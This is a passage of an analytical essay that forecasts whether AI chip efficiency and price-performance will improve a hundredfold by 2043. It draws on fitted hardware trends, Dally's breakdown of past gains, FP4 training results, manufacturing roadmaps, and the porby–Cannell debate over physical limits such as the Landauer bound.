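| Speed per dollar, Epoch AI's 37% | Leading data-centre GPUs | 2.2 | 540 | 2037 |
| Performance per dollar, weighted by spending | 24 chips, sales of 2023–2025 | 1.7 | 2,900 | 2034 |
| 16-bit speed per dollar, no inflation adjustment | Nvidia data-centre GPUs, 2007–2025 | 2.0 | 940 | 2036 |
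| 16-bit speed | 102 Nvidia data-centre GPUs, 2007–2025 | 1.4 | 16,000 | 2032 |
| 32-bit energy efficiency | 43 machine-learning chips, 2010–2023 | 3.0 | 100 | 2042 |
| 16-bit energy efficiency | Leading chips, to 2024 | 2.1 | 840 | 2036 |
| 16-bit energy efficiency | Best Nvidia chip of each year, 2007–2025 | 1.6 | 6,700 | 2033 |
| 16-bit energy efficiency | V100 to B300, 2017–2025 | 3.5 | 53 | 2046 |

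Every published fit in the table reaches a hundredfold gain before 2043, though some barely do. The trend through the five server chips is the only one that does not, and it is also the closest match to the version of the forecast that an outsider could check.

### How the error grows with the horizon

The interval around a fitted slope is a poor guide to the uncertainty twenty years ahead because it covers only uncertainty about the past average. For the 470 GPUs, doubling times of 2.24 and 2.72 years give twenty-year multiples of about 490 and 160. If this range covered all the uncertainty, a hundredfold gain in price-performance would be almost certain. The average looks precise because the sample includes many chips, but they all come from the same fifteen years of industrial history.

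In *How predictable is technological progress?* (2016), J. Doyne Farmer and François Lafond derived a wider range and tested it against the records of dozens of technologies. They treat progress as a random walk with drift. Each year, the logarithm of the measure rises by an average amount μ (the drift) plus a random shock with standard deviation σ. Shocks are permanent, so after a bad year progress continues from the lower level.

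A forecast made this way can be wrong for two reasons. Over τ future years, the shocks add up to a variance of σ²τ. The forecaster also has to estimate the drift from m past years. That estimate has a variance of σ²/m, and the mistake repeats every year, which contributes σ²τ²/m. Together:

variance of the log forecast ≈ σ² (τ + τ²/m)

Future shocks add more to the forecast error than the error in the estimated drift does until the horizon exceeds the length of the record, after which the drift error is larger. The length of the record, m, is counted in years, so having data on 470 chips instead of 50 doesn't increase it.

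Epoch AI's yearly figures allow only a very rough estimate of σ for price-performance. Chips bought in 2024 were 23% better per dollar than those bought in 2023, and chips bought in 2025 were 91% better than those bought in 2024. The standard deviation of the two logarithmic changes is 0.31. For 16-bit energy efficiency, the five server chips from the V100 to the B300 give a σ of about 0.19, after allowing for the uneven gaps between their release dates. Neither sample is large enough to trust, but an assumed σ of 0.2, varied between 0.1 and 0.3, roughly covers both estimates.

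For the 470 GPUs, a doubling time of 2.46 years gives a drift of ln 2 / 2.46 = 0.282 a year. Over twenty years, the logarithm rises by 5.63, which is a 280-fold increase. With σ = 0.2 and fifteen years of data, the variance is 0.04 × (20 + 400/15) = 1.87, so the standard deviation is 1.37. The middle 90% of outcomes runs from about 30-fold to 2,600-fold. A 100-fold increase has a logarithm of 4.61, which is 0.75 standard deviations below the central forecast, so under a normal distribution 77% of outcomes exceed 100-fold.

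The probability of a hundredfold gain per dollar is 93% with σ = 0.1 and 69% with σ = 0.3. Cannell's 65% is therefore slightly more cautious than the price trend available when he gave it would suggest. He may not have expected much of a slowdown, particularly if he thought progress was uneven.

The same calculation gives a range too wide to be useful for the 49% trend, because three years of sales provide almost no information about the 2040s. With two yearly changes and σ = 0.31, the standard deviation after twenty years is 4.6, so the 90% range extends about 2,000-fold in each direction from the central forecast.

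The formula is only approximate here because it assumes that the forecaster averages yearly changes instead of fitting a line. It also treats the shocks as independent. Farmer and Lafond considered shocks that partly carry over from one year to the next, which widen the error range further. Chip generations last about two years, which probably causes some of this carry-over.

### What a 70% credence implies

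The table below gives the probability of at least a hundredfold gain in twenty years if each trend continues and only random shocks cause deviations from it. Epoch AI's 40% figure has no stated start date, so the probability for that trend is based on an assumed thirteen years of data.

| Trend | Years of data | Central multiple | σ = 0.1 | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit energy efficiency, V100 to B300 | 8 | 53 | 23% | 35% | 40% |
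| 32-bit energy efficiency, machine-learning chips | 13 | 100 | 51% | 50% | 50% |
| 32-bit speed per dollar, 470 GPUs | 15 | 280 | 93% | 77% | 69% |
| 16-bit energy efficiency, leading chips | 13 (assumed) | 840 | over 99% | 93% | 84% |
| 16-bit energy efficiency, best Nvidia chip of each year | 18 | 6,700 | over 99% | over 99% | 98% |

For energy efficiency, the probability ranges from about a third to near certainty, and it depends far more on the choice of trend than on σ. More noise moves every probability towards 50%, so a forecaster who is very unsure about the future has little reason to give a probability above 90% or below 20%.

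With σ = 0.2 and thirteen years of data, a credence of 70% implies a central forecast of about 210-fold growth, or a doubling every 2.6 years. The implied doubling time is 2.8 years with σ = 0.1 and 2.4 years with σ = 0.3.

Therefore, porby's 70% implies average growth of about 31% a year, or a doubling every 2.6 years. This is a moderate slowdown from the leading chips' 40% a year, the same rate as the post-2000 version of Koomey's law, and faster than the 32-bit trend or the five server chips. Since porby said he expected doubling times to lengthen, his number makes most sense if he had a faster starting trend in mind, one that counts at least some of the gains from specialised circuits and shorter formats.

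He could also have reached 70% without expecting a gradual slowdown. Giving a 60% chance to the fast trend of the leading chips, which implies 93%, and a 40% chance to the slow trend of the server chips, which implies 35%, also yields about 70%. In that case, the forecast depends mostly on which trend is the right one to extend, and a few more chip generations should largely settle that.

### Constant, decaying and production-driven growth

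All of these calculations assume a constant average rate. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023), by Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders, does too. It considers the same deadline as porby's essay but reaches a far more sceptical conclusion about AGI. It projects a hardware gain of about 38-fold in fifteen years, or 27% a year. Continued for twenty years, that rate gives about 130-fold, so even this paper's hardware trend would satisfy the hundredfold forecast.

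Parsa, Han and Choi (2026), in *Can the Cloud Drive?*, let the rate decay. They needed a projection of chip speed in order to judge when remote data centres could steer self-driving cars. Their growth rate t years after 2025 is

r(t) = 10% + (64% − 10%) × e^(−0.15t)

The initial growth rate of 64% a year comes from the increase in 16-bit speed between the A100 and the B300. Growth then slows toward 10% a year, with the excess over 10% halving every 4.6 years. In this projection, chips become about 7 times faster by 2030 and 56 times faster by 2040. Extending the same formula to 2045 gives roughly 110 times.

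After fifteen years, the projection with a decaying growth rate is well ahead, at 56-fold against 38-fold for the constant rate. But its yearly growth falls below 27% by about 2033, and the constant-rate projection catches up after eighteen or nineteen years. Both then pass a hundredfold at nearly the same time, so asking only whether there will be a hundredfold gain in twenty years doesn't distinguish them. They differ greatly after that, with growth staying at 27% a year in one and approaching 10% in the other.

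The starting rate in the decaying version looks too high. Parsa and colleagues give the B300 a 16-bit speed of 3,750 TFLOP/s, whereas the 8-bit speed that Del Sozzo and colleagues list implies about 2,250. With the lower number, growth since the A100 was 48% a year, and the same formula gives only 28-fold growth by 2040 and about 50-fold by 2045. The 10% floor and the speed of the decay are also largely assumptions, because four chips are too few to estimate where growth will level off. The projection covers speed per chip, so it would overstate the gain per joule if chips continue to draw more power.

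Wright's law replaces the calendar with experience. In 1936 the aeronautical engineer Theodore Wright observed that the labour needed to build an aeroplane fell by a constant percentage each time the total number built doubled. For chips, the equivalent rule is that performance per dollar rises by a constant percentage with each doubling of all the computing capacity made so far:

performance per dollar = A × Q^w

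Q is cumulative production, and A and w are constants. If Q grows at a steady rate, so does performance per dollar, and the result looks like an ordinary trend over time. Past data from a steadily expanding industry therefore can't show which of the two rules is right, because their predictions differ only when the growth rate of production changes.

Epoch AI's sales table gives a rough estimate of w. In 2023, the industry sold as much computing capacity as $34 billion would have bought in H100s at their 2025 price. By the end of 2025, the running total had reached $572 billion, about four doublings. Over the same two years, average performance per dollar rose 2.6-fold, or a little over 25% per doubling. This estimate is crude because it leaves out everything sold before 2023 and depends on a single switch to Blackwell. Causation may also run the other way, since better chips attract more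 buyers.

At that rate, a hundredfold gain requires almost twenty doublings of cumulative production. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter grows 2.5-fold a year. If cumulative production grew at that pace, it would double about 1.3 times a year, and the hundredfold gain would take about fifteen years.

If spending instead stayed at its late-2025 level of about $60 billion a quarter, production would still grow, because each dollar would buy more computing capacity over time. But cumulative capacity would double fewer than six times in twenty years, and performance per dollar would rise only about fourfold. If Wright's law is right, the constant-rate trends will hold only as long as companies keep buying much more computing capacity every year.

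## Separating the sources of past gains

A line fitted to past chips shows how fast they improved but not why. If most of the improvement came from steps that designers can take only once, growth will slow when those steps run out, even if the line fits the past data well. A forecaster can check for this by splitting the past gain into its causes and estimating how much more improvement each can provide.

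### Dally's breakdown of a thousandfold gain

The best-known breakdown comes from *Hardware for Deep Learning* (2023), by Nvidia's chief scientist, Bill Dally. He compared the peak inference speeds of Nvidia chips over ten years. Speed rose roughly a thousandfold, from 3.94 trillion operations per second on the K20X in 2012 to about 4,000 trillion on the H100 in 2022. Dally attributed the increase to four causes.

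| Cause | Factor | Share of the gain on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter number formats (32 bits to 8) | 16 | 40% |
| Complex instructions | 12.5 | 37% |
| Manufacturing process (28 nm to 5 nm) | 2.5 | 13% |
| Sparsity | 2 | 10% |
| Product | 1,000 | 100% |

Manufacturing contributed much less than the popular idea of Moore's law would suggest. A factor of 2.5 in ten years is 9.6% a year.

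In *DL Efficiency Through Technology*, Dally (2024) extended the comparison to the B200, which reaches 20,000 trillion operations per second in FP4. He raised the format factor to 32 and the process factor to 3, and added a factor of 2 for the B200's second die. The five factors multiply to 4,800, close to the measured gain of about 5,000. But he put the energy efficiency gain at only 1,250-fold, which means the B200 draws about four times as much power as the K20X. Both of his end points also count sparse speed. Without it, the efficiency gain over the twelve years is about 625-fold.

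These factors are one engineer's attributions, and the same total can be split differently. Epoch AI compared number formats on the same chip and found that the H100 performs 8-bit operations about 30 times as fast as ordinary 32-bit ones. Its ordinary 32-bit speed is about 67 trillion operations per second, 17 times the K20X's. Sparsity doubles the 8-bit speed, so the total gain is 17 × 30 × 2, or 1,020. In this split, shorter formats and tensor cores together account for a factor of 30, compared with 200 in Dally's. The factor of 17 covers everything that also speeds up ordinary arithmetic, such as smaller transistors, better circuits and more power.

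The second split isolates the slower, steadier part of the gain. Power roughly tripled, from 235 watts to 700, so ordinary 32-bit operations per joule rose about 5.6-fold in ten years, or 19% a year. That is close to the 22% a year for 16-bit operations per joule across the GPUs from the V100 to the B300, which all have tensor cores. At 19% a year, efficiency would grow only about 31-fold in twenty years. The rate may be a little low, because Nvidia has had less reason to improve ordinary 32-bit circuits since it introduced tensor cores.

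### How each factor works

Smaller transistors let engineers fit more arithmetic units on a chip, and each switch uses less energy. The names of process nodes exaggerate the shrinkage. Dally said in a talk transcribed in *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series* (2026) that wire spacing shrank by slightly less than a factor of three between "28 nm" and "4 nm", although the names suggest a factor of seven. He used performance per watt to estimate the factor gained from process improvements.

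Complex instructions save energy on overhead, the work a GPU does besides the arithmetic itself. Before a GPU can multiply, it must fetch an instruction, decode it and fetch the numbers. By Dally's figures, which assume an old 45 nm process throughout, this uses about 30 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per instruction. A 16-bit multiplication and addition use only 1.5 picojoules, so about 95% of the energy goes to overhead.

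The V100's tensor cores spread the overhead of each instruction over more arithmetic. One instruction multiplies two 4 × 4 matrices and adds a third. Its 128 operations use 110 picojoules, with the same 30 picojoules of overhead. The energy per operation falls from 15.8 picojoules to 1.1, a 14-fold gain that is close to Dally's figure of 12.5. He put the overhead in Nvidia's current GPUs at about 11%. Removing all of it would raise efficiency by only about 12%, so little gain remains from this source.

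Shorter number formats allow smaller multiplier circuits. Long multiplication multiplies every digit of one number by every digit of the other, so a circuit for numbers half as long needs about a quarter of the area and energy. The savings elsewhere are smaller. By Dally's figures, a 32-bit floating-point multiplication takes 3.7 picojoules and a 16-bit one takes 1.1, while the corresponding additions take 0.9 and 0.4. The energy for moving a number falls only in proportion to its length.

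Dally credits a fourfold gain to each of the first two halvings of number length, from 32 bits to 16 and from 16 to 8. But Del Sozzo and colleagues note that a chip's peak speed usually only doubles when the number of bits halves, so some of the sixteenfold gain that Dally credits to number formats probably had other causes.

Sparsity helps mainly with finished models. Developers set the smallest weights to zero in the required two-out-of-four pattern, then retrain the model to recover the lost accuracy. Dally said he spent four or five years trying to exploit irregular patterns of zeros before he succeeded by forcing the zeros into a regular pattern.

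Larger packages make GPUs faster without making each operation cheaper. According to Nvidia, Blackwell Ultra (the B300's generation) has 208 billion transistors, 2.6 times as many as Hopper, but it also has twice as many dies, so each die has only 1.3 times as many transistors.

### Training in four bits

Developers already train large models in FP8, but how well FP4 works is still an open question. Four bits can encode only sixteen values. Nvidia's version, NVFP4, gives every group of sixteen numbers a shared 8-bit scale factor, so that a group of very small numbers can still use the whole range. The scale factor adds half a bit per number, for a total of 4.5 bits.

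Researchers measure the damage from lower precision by training the same model in two formats and comparing the loss, the average error in predicting the next token. Nvidia's *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) uses an FP8 run as the reference, and its *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) uses BF16. *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* (Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues, 2026) combines the best features of several earlier methods, and *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026) compares six 4-bit variants on one model.

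| Source | Weights in the model | Training tokens | Final loss above the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* | 12 billion | 10 trillion | slightly over 1.5% |
| *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* | two models, with 3 billion and 8 billion active per token | up to 25 trillion | under 1% and under 0.6% |
| Agrusa and colleagues | 8 billion | 1 trillion | under 1.2% |
| Agrusa and colleagues | 30 billion, 3 billion active per token | 1 trillion | under 0.81% |
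| *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* | 8 billion | 160 billion | 0.87% to 2.88% |

FP4 training therefore works on models of moderate size, with a small loss in quality. Most of this evidence comes from Nvidia, which sells the chips, although Agrusa's co-authors include researchers at an Austrian institute and at Red Hat.

The best results come from keeping some layers in a longer format. Agrusa and colleagues left the last 15% of each network in BF16. When they put every layer of the 8-billion-weight model in FP4, training broke down after about 300 billion tokens. They also found that the ranking of methods didn't settle until well past 150 billion tokens, so a short test can make a poor method look good.

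Keeping some layers in BF16 slows the run considerably. On a B200, FP4 is four times as fast as BF16, so if all layers involve equal work and run at peak speed, a run with 15% of the work left in BF16 takes 0.85/4 + 0.15 = 0.36 times as long as one entirely in BF16. An FP8 run takes half as long as a BF16 run, so the gain from FP8 to FP4 is 1.4-fold, not twofold. On Rubin, whose BF16 speed lags further behind its lower-precision speeds, the mixed run would be slightly slower than one entirely in FP8. Developers will get most of the benefit of FP4 on that chip only if the sensitive layers tolerate FP8.

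#### What a 1% loss gap costs

A gap of 1% sounds negligible, but loss falls slowly as training compute grows. Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted a widely used scaling law in 2022:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, N the number of weights and D the number of training tokens. The constant E, 1.69 in their fit, is the part of the loss that no amount of training removes. For a model with 12 billion weights and 10 trillion tokens, the law predicts a loss of 1.94, which can fall by only about 0.25 more. By the same law, shrinking the model and the data together until the run used about 40% less compute would raise the loss by 1%. A 1.5% higher loss is equivalent to losing about half the compute, which would cancel the doubling of peak speed from FP8 to FP4.

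This conversion is rough because the constants come from other models and data, and it may be too pessimistic. In Nvidia's 12-billion-weight experiment, FP4 had little effect on scores in practical tests, and switching to BF16 for the last phase of training reduced the loss gap.

#### Scaling laws for precision

In *Scaling Laws for Precision*, Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024) proposed that training in a shorter format is like training a smaller model. In the formula above, N becomes ρN, where ρ is a fraction that falls as the format gets shorter. If this is the only effect, a developer can compensate with a larger model, and a short format is worth using whenever its extra speed offsets the extra computation that the larger model needs.

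The best trade-off depends on the training method. *Scaling Laws for Floating Point Quantization Training* (2025) estimates that it lies between 4 and 8 bits over a broad range of compute budgets. *QuEST* (2025) describes a method that keeps training stable even with one-bit weights and activations (the numbers that pass between layers), but the best trade-off with that method is still about 4 bits, slightly better than 3.

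Kim, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Mixed Precision Scaling Laws for Quantized Pretraining*, argue that some of the damage doesn't go away with a larger model or more data. Their law is

L = (A(ρ_N N)^−α + B(ρ_D D)^−β)^γ + ε_f + ε_b + E

The factors ρ_N and ρ_D shrink the effective size of the model and the data. The two ε terms are permanent errors caused by rounding, one when the model makes predictions and the other when it computes corrections to the weights.

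A simplified example in the paper shows how a permanent error can arise. A weight has an ideal value of 0.25, but the format holds only whole numbers, so the best available value is 0, with a squared error of 0.0625. Training keeps a precise copy of the weight but calculates each correction from the rounded value. While the rounded value is 0, the corrections push the copy up. When the copy reaches 0.5, it rounds to 1, and a correction three times as large pushes it back down. The rounded weight therefore spends a quarter of its time at 1, and the average squared error is 0.1875, three times the minimum, however long training continues.

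If Kim and colleagues are right, the best precision rises with the compute budget, because larger runs reduce the other errors but not the permanent one. They present this as a departure from earlier laws, though *Scaling Laws for Floating Point Quantization Training* also has the best precision rising with compute. For hardware forecasts, a rising best precision would mean that the largest training runs benefit least from the shortest formats. But Kim and colleagues' own models had at most 0.9 billion weights. The smaller gap for the larger Nemotron model doesn't settle the matter, because both kinds of law allow the gap to shrink at first and differ on whether it eventually stops shrinking.

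#### Why the steps from 32 to 4 bits won't repeat

Going from 32 bits to 4 took three halvings, and only two more remain before a number has a single bit. If each still doubled peak speed, together they would quadruple it. The actual gain would probably be smaller. With a scale factor for every sixteen numbers, a 2-bit format takes up 2.5 bits per number, which reduces data movement only 1.8-fold compared with NVFP4. Chips also have to add up the products in a longer format, and that work doesn't shrink as the inputs get shorter.

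Dally is more optimistic. He said in Singapore that designers could go "quite a bit less than four bits", and that clever coding can store a symbol in less than one bit on average. But he conceded that whatever follows FP4 would be harder than the easy steps already taken.

Part of the recent gain in short formats comes from Nvidia giving them more of the chip. Rubin's shortest format is 8.8 times as fast as its 16-bit one, compared with twice as fast on the H100, and one more halving of the number of bits can't explain the difference. Some of the space came from 64-bit circuits for scientific computing, which Nvidia can reassign only once. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the 64-bit speed of Nvidia's top chips peaked with the H100, and the B300 has so few 64-bit units that they left it out of that trend.

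### What manufacturing can still add

At the pace Dally reports, better manufacturing would multiply efficiency by about six over twenty years. Whether that pace lasts depends on several technologies that are improving at very different rates.

Logic circuits, which do the arithmetic, are still getting denser, but only modestly. *The pace of progress, 4 years later*, by the pseudonymous author Veedrac, reports that TSMC's 3 nm node raised the density of the densest chips by about 35%. TSMC is targeting at least 15% more density for its 2 nm node than for the previous one, and about another 20% for A14, planned for production in 2028. Together, these two gains would raise density by roughly 40% in five years, whereas doubling every two years would raise it more than fivefold.

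TSMC's targets for energy are better. It promises 25% to 30% less power at the same speed for 2 nm, and up to 30% less again for A14. If both nodes meet these targets, efficiency improves by a factor of 1.8 to 2 in about five years, or 12% to 15% a year, which is faster than Dally's 9.6%. But a manufacturer's targets describe logic circuits under favourable conditions, and a GPU also uses energy for memory and long wires.

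#### SRAM and DRAM

SRAM, the fast on-chip memory where a GPU keeps the numbers it is about to use, has almost stopped shrinking. An SRAM cell is the same size in the N3E version of TSMC's 3 nm node as in its 5 nm node. TSMC and Intel both claim a density of 38 megabits per square millimetre for their next nodes, a gain of just under 20% after a long gap.

This matters because memory fills much of an AI chip. In *Computational Challenges on the Road to AGI* (2026), John Hennessy of Stanford University reports that memory takes up 44% of the area of Google's second-generation TPU and arithmetic 39%, with connections and control taking up the rest. If a new process halved the area of everything except the memory, the same design would still need 72% of its old area, and density would rise only 1.4-fold. Designers could leave out some of the SRAM, but the chip would then have to fetch more data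 from outside. According to Dally, reading a 32-bit number from off-chip memory takes 640 picojoules, compared with 5 from a small SRAM nearby.

The off-chip memory is DRAM, whose density has been doubling about once a decade, or 7% a year. Yet the memory of each year's best Nvidia chip has grown by about 30% a year. Manufacturers achieved much of that by stacking DRAM dies into high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and putting more stacks beside each GPU. According to Hennessy, HBM has 15 times the bandwidth per channel of ordinary memory modules and uses a quarter of the power per access, but does not shorten the delay before data arrives. Memory makers now plan 3D DRAM, with cells built in layers within a single die. This could restart growth in density, though it has not yet been proven in mass production.

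#### Roadmaps and workarounds

The International Roadmap for Devices and Systems (IRDS) is the chip industry's joint forecast of manufacturing. An earlier edition projected a half-pitch (half the distance from one wire to the next) of 8 nm in 2028. After about four years of revisions, the current edition puts 8 nm in 2033 and 7 nm in 2034.

The IRDS partly explains the delay by saying that manufacturers have found other ways to pack circuits closely. If that is right, the delay reflects a change of method as much as a failure, though it does mean that future gains depend less on shrinking wires and transistors. A 2022 roadmap from imec, a Belgian research centre, is consistent with this. In it, the wire pitch falls only from 21 nm at the 2 nm node to between 12 and 16 nm in 2036, and stacking transistors on top of each other provides much of the density.

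Backside power is the nearest of the alternatives. Chips normally carry power and signals in the same layers of wiring above the transistors. Moving the power wires underneath frees space, so a circuit can take up less area without smaller features. TSMC promises up to 10% more density and 15% to 20% less power for A16, its first node with this design, than for the 2 nm version before it. A manufacturer can move the power wires only once, so the gain doesn't repeat with each node.

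Stacking layers of logic could add many more transistors per package, and the shorter wires would save some energy. Heat is the main obstacle, because every layer produces it and the inner layers are hard to cool. Hennessy also lists the density of connections between layers and the share of working chips as problems.

Advanced packaging is already in use. SemiAnalysis reports that Rubin has separate smaller dies for communication, which frees room on its two main dies for arithmetic. In March 2025, Nvidia announced a plan for Rubin Ultra, with four large dies in one package. The extra dies will make the package faster but won't increase its FLOP per joule.

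### What each lever has left

Better circuits and less data movement are the two remaining sources of efficiency besides formats and manufacturing. In 2024, Dally expected about another tenfold gain from data movement, sparsity and number formats combined, but he gave no date. If manufacturing continued at its past pace and added a factor of six over twenty years, the total gain would be about 60-fold.

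An experimental Nvidia accelerator provides some evidence that better design could still improve energy efficiency. It performed 95.6 trillion 4-bit operations per joule, about 7.5 times the B300's dense FP4 figure, on an older 5 nm process. The comparison favours the accelerator, which covers only 0.153 square millimetres, ran at very low voltage and worked on data that was half zeros. A full GPU also has to move data across a large package and to and from DRAM.

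Hennessy thinks that designers have "largely harvested" the easy gains from specialised chips. Future inventions could add gains that no list of known methods includes. A list from 2012 might well have missed tensor cores, which brought a gain of about a factor of twelve. Merritt's *Heeding Huang's Law*, Nvidia's own report on Dally's 2023 talk, describes constant invention as central to how the company now improves its chips. But tensor cores worked because about 95% of the energy was going on overhead, and no waste on that scale is visible now. In another accelerator that Dally's team built, arithmetic used 47% of the energy, and data movement and memory used most of the rest. Eliminating everything except the arithmetic would only about double its efficiency.

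The table below gives rough judgements of how much each lever could raise dense FLOP per joule between the H100 and 2043. The levers are unlikely to all end up at the same end of their ranges. For BF16, the ranges multiply to a total gain of between 7-fold and 44-fold, so a hundredfold gain would need something that isn't in the table. For the shortest format in which developers train leading models, the total is between about 26-fold and 400-fold, and a hundredfold gain is near the middle of that range on a logarithmic scale.

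| Lever | Past factor | Plausible remaining factor | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter formats and more silicon for them | 16× by 2022, 32× by 2024 | 1× in BF16; 4–9× in the shortest training format | Rubin's lead in FP4 already provides 4.4× if FP4 training becomes standard; at most two halvings remain |
| Complex instructions | 12.5× | 1.1× | Overhead is down to about 11% |
| Manufacturing | 2.5× in ten years | 3–8× | The past pace gives 6×; TSMC's energy targets are faster, but SRAM has stalled and the IRDS has slipped |
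| Circuits and data movement | about 2×, from the 32-bit trend after removing the process factor | 2–5× | Dally's tenfold estimate, which also includes formats and sparsity; the experimental accelerator |
| Sparsity | 2× | 1× in dense FLOP; up to 2× for some finished models | Ordinary training rarely fits the required pattern |
| Larger packages and more power | 4× in power from the K20X to the B200 | 1× per joule | Speed and power rise together |

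## Estimating the physical ceiling

Future inventions could go beyond the known ways of improving chips, so forecasters also estimate how much more efficient physics allows chips to become. Their estimates range from about 200-fold to several million-fold. The high estimates come from a limit on any machine that erases information, and the low ones come from limits on today's kind of transistor.

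### The Landauer limit and porby's million

In 1961, Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, argued that erasing a bit has a minimum energy cost. Before erasure the bit may be 0 or 1, and afterwards it is always 0, so two possible states of the memory have become one. The second law of thermodynamics doesn't allow the total number of possible states to shrink, so the surroundings have to make up the difference by absorbing heat. The least possible heat is

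E = kT ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin, and T is the absolute temperature. At 27 °C the limit is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit. Running the chip colder lowers the limit, but even a perfect refrigerator would use as much energy as the colder chip saved.

Ordinary arithmetic erases bits. For example, a circuit that adds 3 and 5 outputs 8, and the inputs can't be recovered from the 8 alone. Multiplying the number of bits erased per operation by kT ln 2, the minimum energy needed to erase one bit, gives a minimum energy per operation.

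porby applied this to the 350-watt H100 card. He used a speed of 378 TFLOP/s, a temperature of 65 °C and 128 erased bits per operation, so the minimum energy for one second of work is

128 × (3.78 × 10¹⁴) × (3.24 × 10⁻²¹ J) = 1.57 × 10⁻⁴ J

The card uses 350 joules in that second, about 2.2 million times as much. That gap is 21 doublings, which would take 55 years at one doubling every 2.6 years. porby rounded this to a factor of a million and about 50 years.

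The speed and power are Nvidia's figures, but the 128 bits are a guess, as porby acknowledged. Combining two 32-bit numbers into one loses about 32 bits of information, and he allowed four times that for intermediate steps. If the true number were ten times higher, the gap would shrink to about 220,000 and the end would come 8.6 years sooner. The temperature is also an assumption, but using 27 °C instead would change the gap by only 13%. The speed is for TF32, a format that rounds its inputs to 19 bits, so counting these as 32-bit operations overstates the work the card does.

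porby didn't expect chips to use the whole gap. He thought a complete chip might get within a factor of a thousand of the limit, which leaves a usable gain of about 2,200-fold. At his doubling time that would take 29 years, consistent with his expectation that efficiency would stagnate between 2040 and 2060. A hundredfold gain would use up 60% of this range on a logarithmic scale. The factor of a thousand is the weakest step. His support for it was that he knew of no strong reason against it and that engineers had already improved efficiency by fourteen orders of magnitude since ENIAC.

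### Cannell's objection and the Apple chips

Cannell objected that the Landauer limit is the wrong yardstick for real logic, because it applies only to a switch that takes forever or fails half the time. The chance that heat alone flips a bit is roughly

p = e^(−E/kT)

where E is the energy barrier that holds the bit in place. At E = kT ln 2, this chance is exactly one half. A usable chip needs a far lower one. An H100 has 80 billion transistors and a clock speed of 1.83 GHz, so if a tenth of them switch in each cycle, the chip makes 1.5 × 10¹⁹ switches a second. Keeping errors down to one a day would take a barrier of about 55 kT, or 2.3 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules, which is 80 times the Landauer limit. Cannell's own figure for reliable logic was around 10⁻¹⁹ joules.

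He added that chips now spend more energy on moving bits than on logic. He cited an engineering estimate that a switch, including the wires next to it, would still need about 2 × 10⁻¹⁸ joules at the end of CMOS scaling. Then he estimated the energy per switch of Nvidia's RTX 4090, a gaming card about to go on sale, by dividing its power by the number of switches per second:

450 W ÷ (0.5 × 76 billion transistors × 2.2 GHz) ≈ 5 × 10⁻¹⁸ J

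The 0.5 comes from assuming that half the transistors switch in each cycle. On this estimate, the card was already within a factor of three of the physical limit, so reducing the energy per switch could contribute very little to a hundredfold gain.

porby replied that the RTX 4090 was a poor test because Nvidia runs it at a very high clock speed and voltage to win benchmarks. One AMD gaming card, he noted, was about 2.5 times as efficient per clock cycle at 1.5 GHz as at 2.6 GHz. He repeated the calculation for two Apple chips, guessing at how they divide their power and transistors. The M1 Ultra, a desktop chip, came out at about the supposed minimum, and the A16, a phone chip, at less than a quarter of it. Either the minimum was wrong or far fewer than half the transistors were switching.

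Cannell accepted that the 0.5 was too high, because parts of a chip sit idle and memory cells switch rarely. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) puts the typical share at around 10%. The table shows how much this changes the estimate.

| Chip | Energy per switch if 50% switch (J) | Multiple of Cannell's minimum | Energy per switch if 10% switch (J) | Multiple of Cannell's minimum |
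|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 4090 | 5.4 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 2.7 | 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 13 |
| M1 Ultra, graphics part | 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 1.1 | 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 5.5 |
| M1 Ultra, processor part | 1.9 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 0.9 | 9.4 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 4.7 |
| A16 | 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁹ | 0.2 | 2.3 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 1.1 |

At 10%, no chip falls below the minimum, so the Apple chips don't contradict it. But the RTX 4090 is then at 13 times the minimum, which greatly weakens Cannell's claim that the limit was near. porby had already argued that more idle silicon would mean more room for improvement.

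Cannell was right that the Landauer limit greatly overstates how much more efficient digital switches can become. porby showed that Cannell's estimate was too rough to place a chip within a factor of three of the physical limit, because it depends on a guess that could be off by a factor of five. Neither calculation is enough to determine how many operations a chip can do per joule, since that also depends on the number of switches per operation. Ho and colleagues calculate that the H100 has about 148,000 transistors for each 16-bit operation it performs in a clock cycle, while a bare 16-bit multiplier needs about 4,800. Some of the other transistors are used for memory and other number formats, but a leaner design could save energy even if switches never improved. porby later explained that his millionfold gap referred to the arithmetic itself, on whatever hardware suits it best.

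### Whether wires have a minimum of their own

Cannell's claim about moving bits started a separate argument. In a longer essay on the brain's efficiency, he modelled a wire as a row of tiles about a nanometre long, each of which must use a Landauer-like amount of energy to pass the bit on. The model gives 10 to 100 femtojoules (10⁻¹⁵ joules) per bit per millimetre. Real chip wires already use about that much, so if the model is right, they have almost no room to improve.

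Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel offered a prize for checking the essay. Steven Byrnes disputed the claim that interconnect losses are already close to their minimum in *My side of an argument with Jacob Cannell about chip interconnect losses* (2023). *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* (2023) reproduces his main argument, which is that when the voltage at one end of a wire a tenth of a millimetre long rises over a tenth of a nanosecond, the voltage along the whole wire rises with it. The wire doesn't copy the bit from one nanometre to the next, so the Landauer cost doesn't apply to each nanometre.

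A commenter called spxtr offered a counterexample, a 100-metre coaxial cable carrying a one-watt signal. About 0.9 watts turns into heat, and the cable can in theory carry 160 billion bits a second. It therefore loses about 0.06 femtojoules per bit per millimetre, less than a hundredth of the model's lowest figure. The cable is too thick to use on a chip, but a law of physics would still apply to it. spxtr attributed the losses in real chips to engineering constraints.

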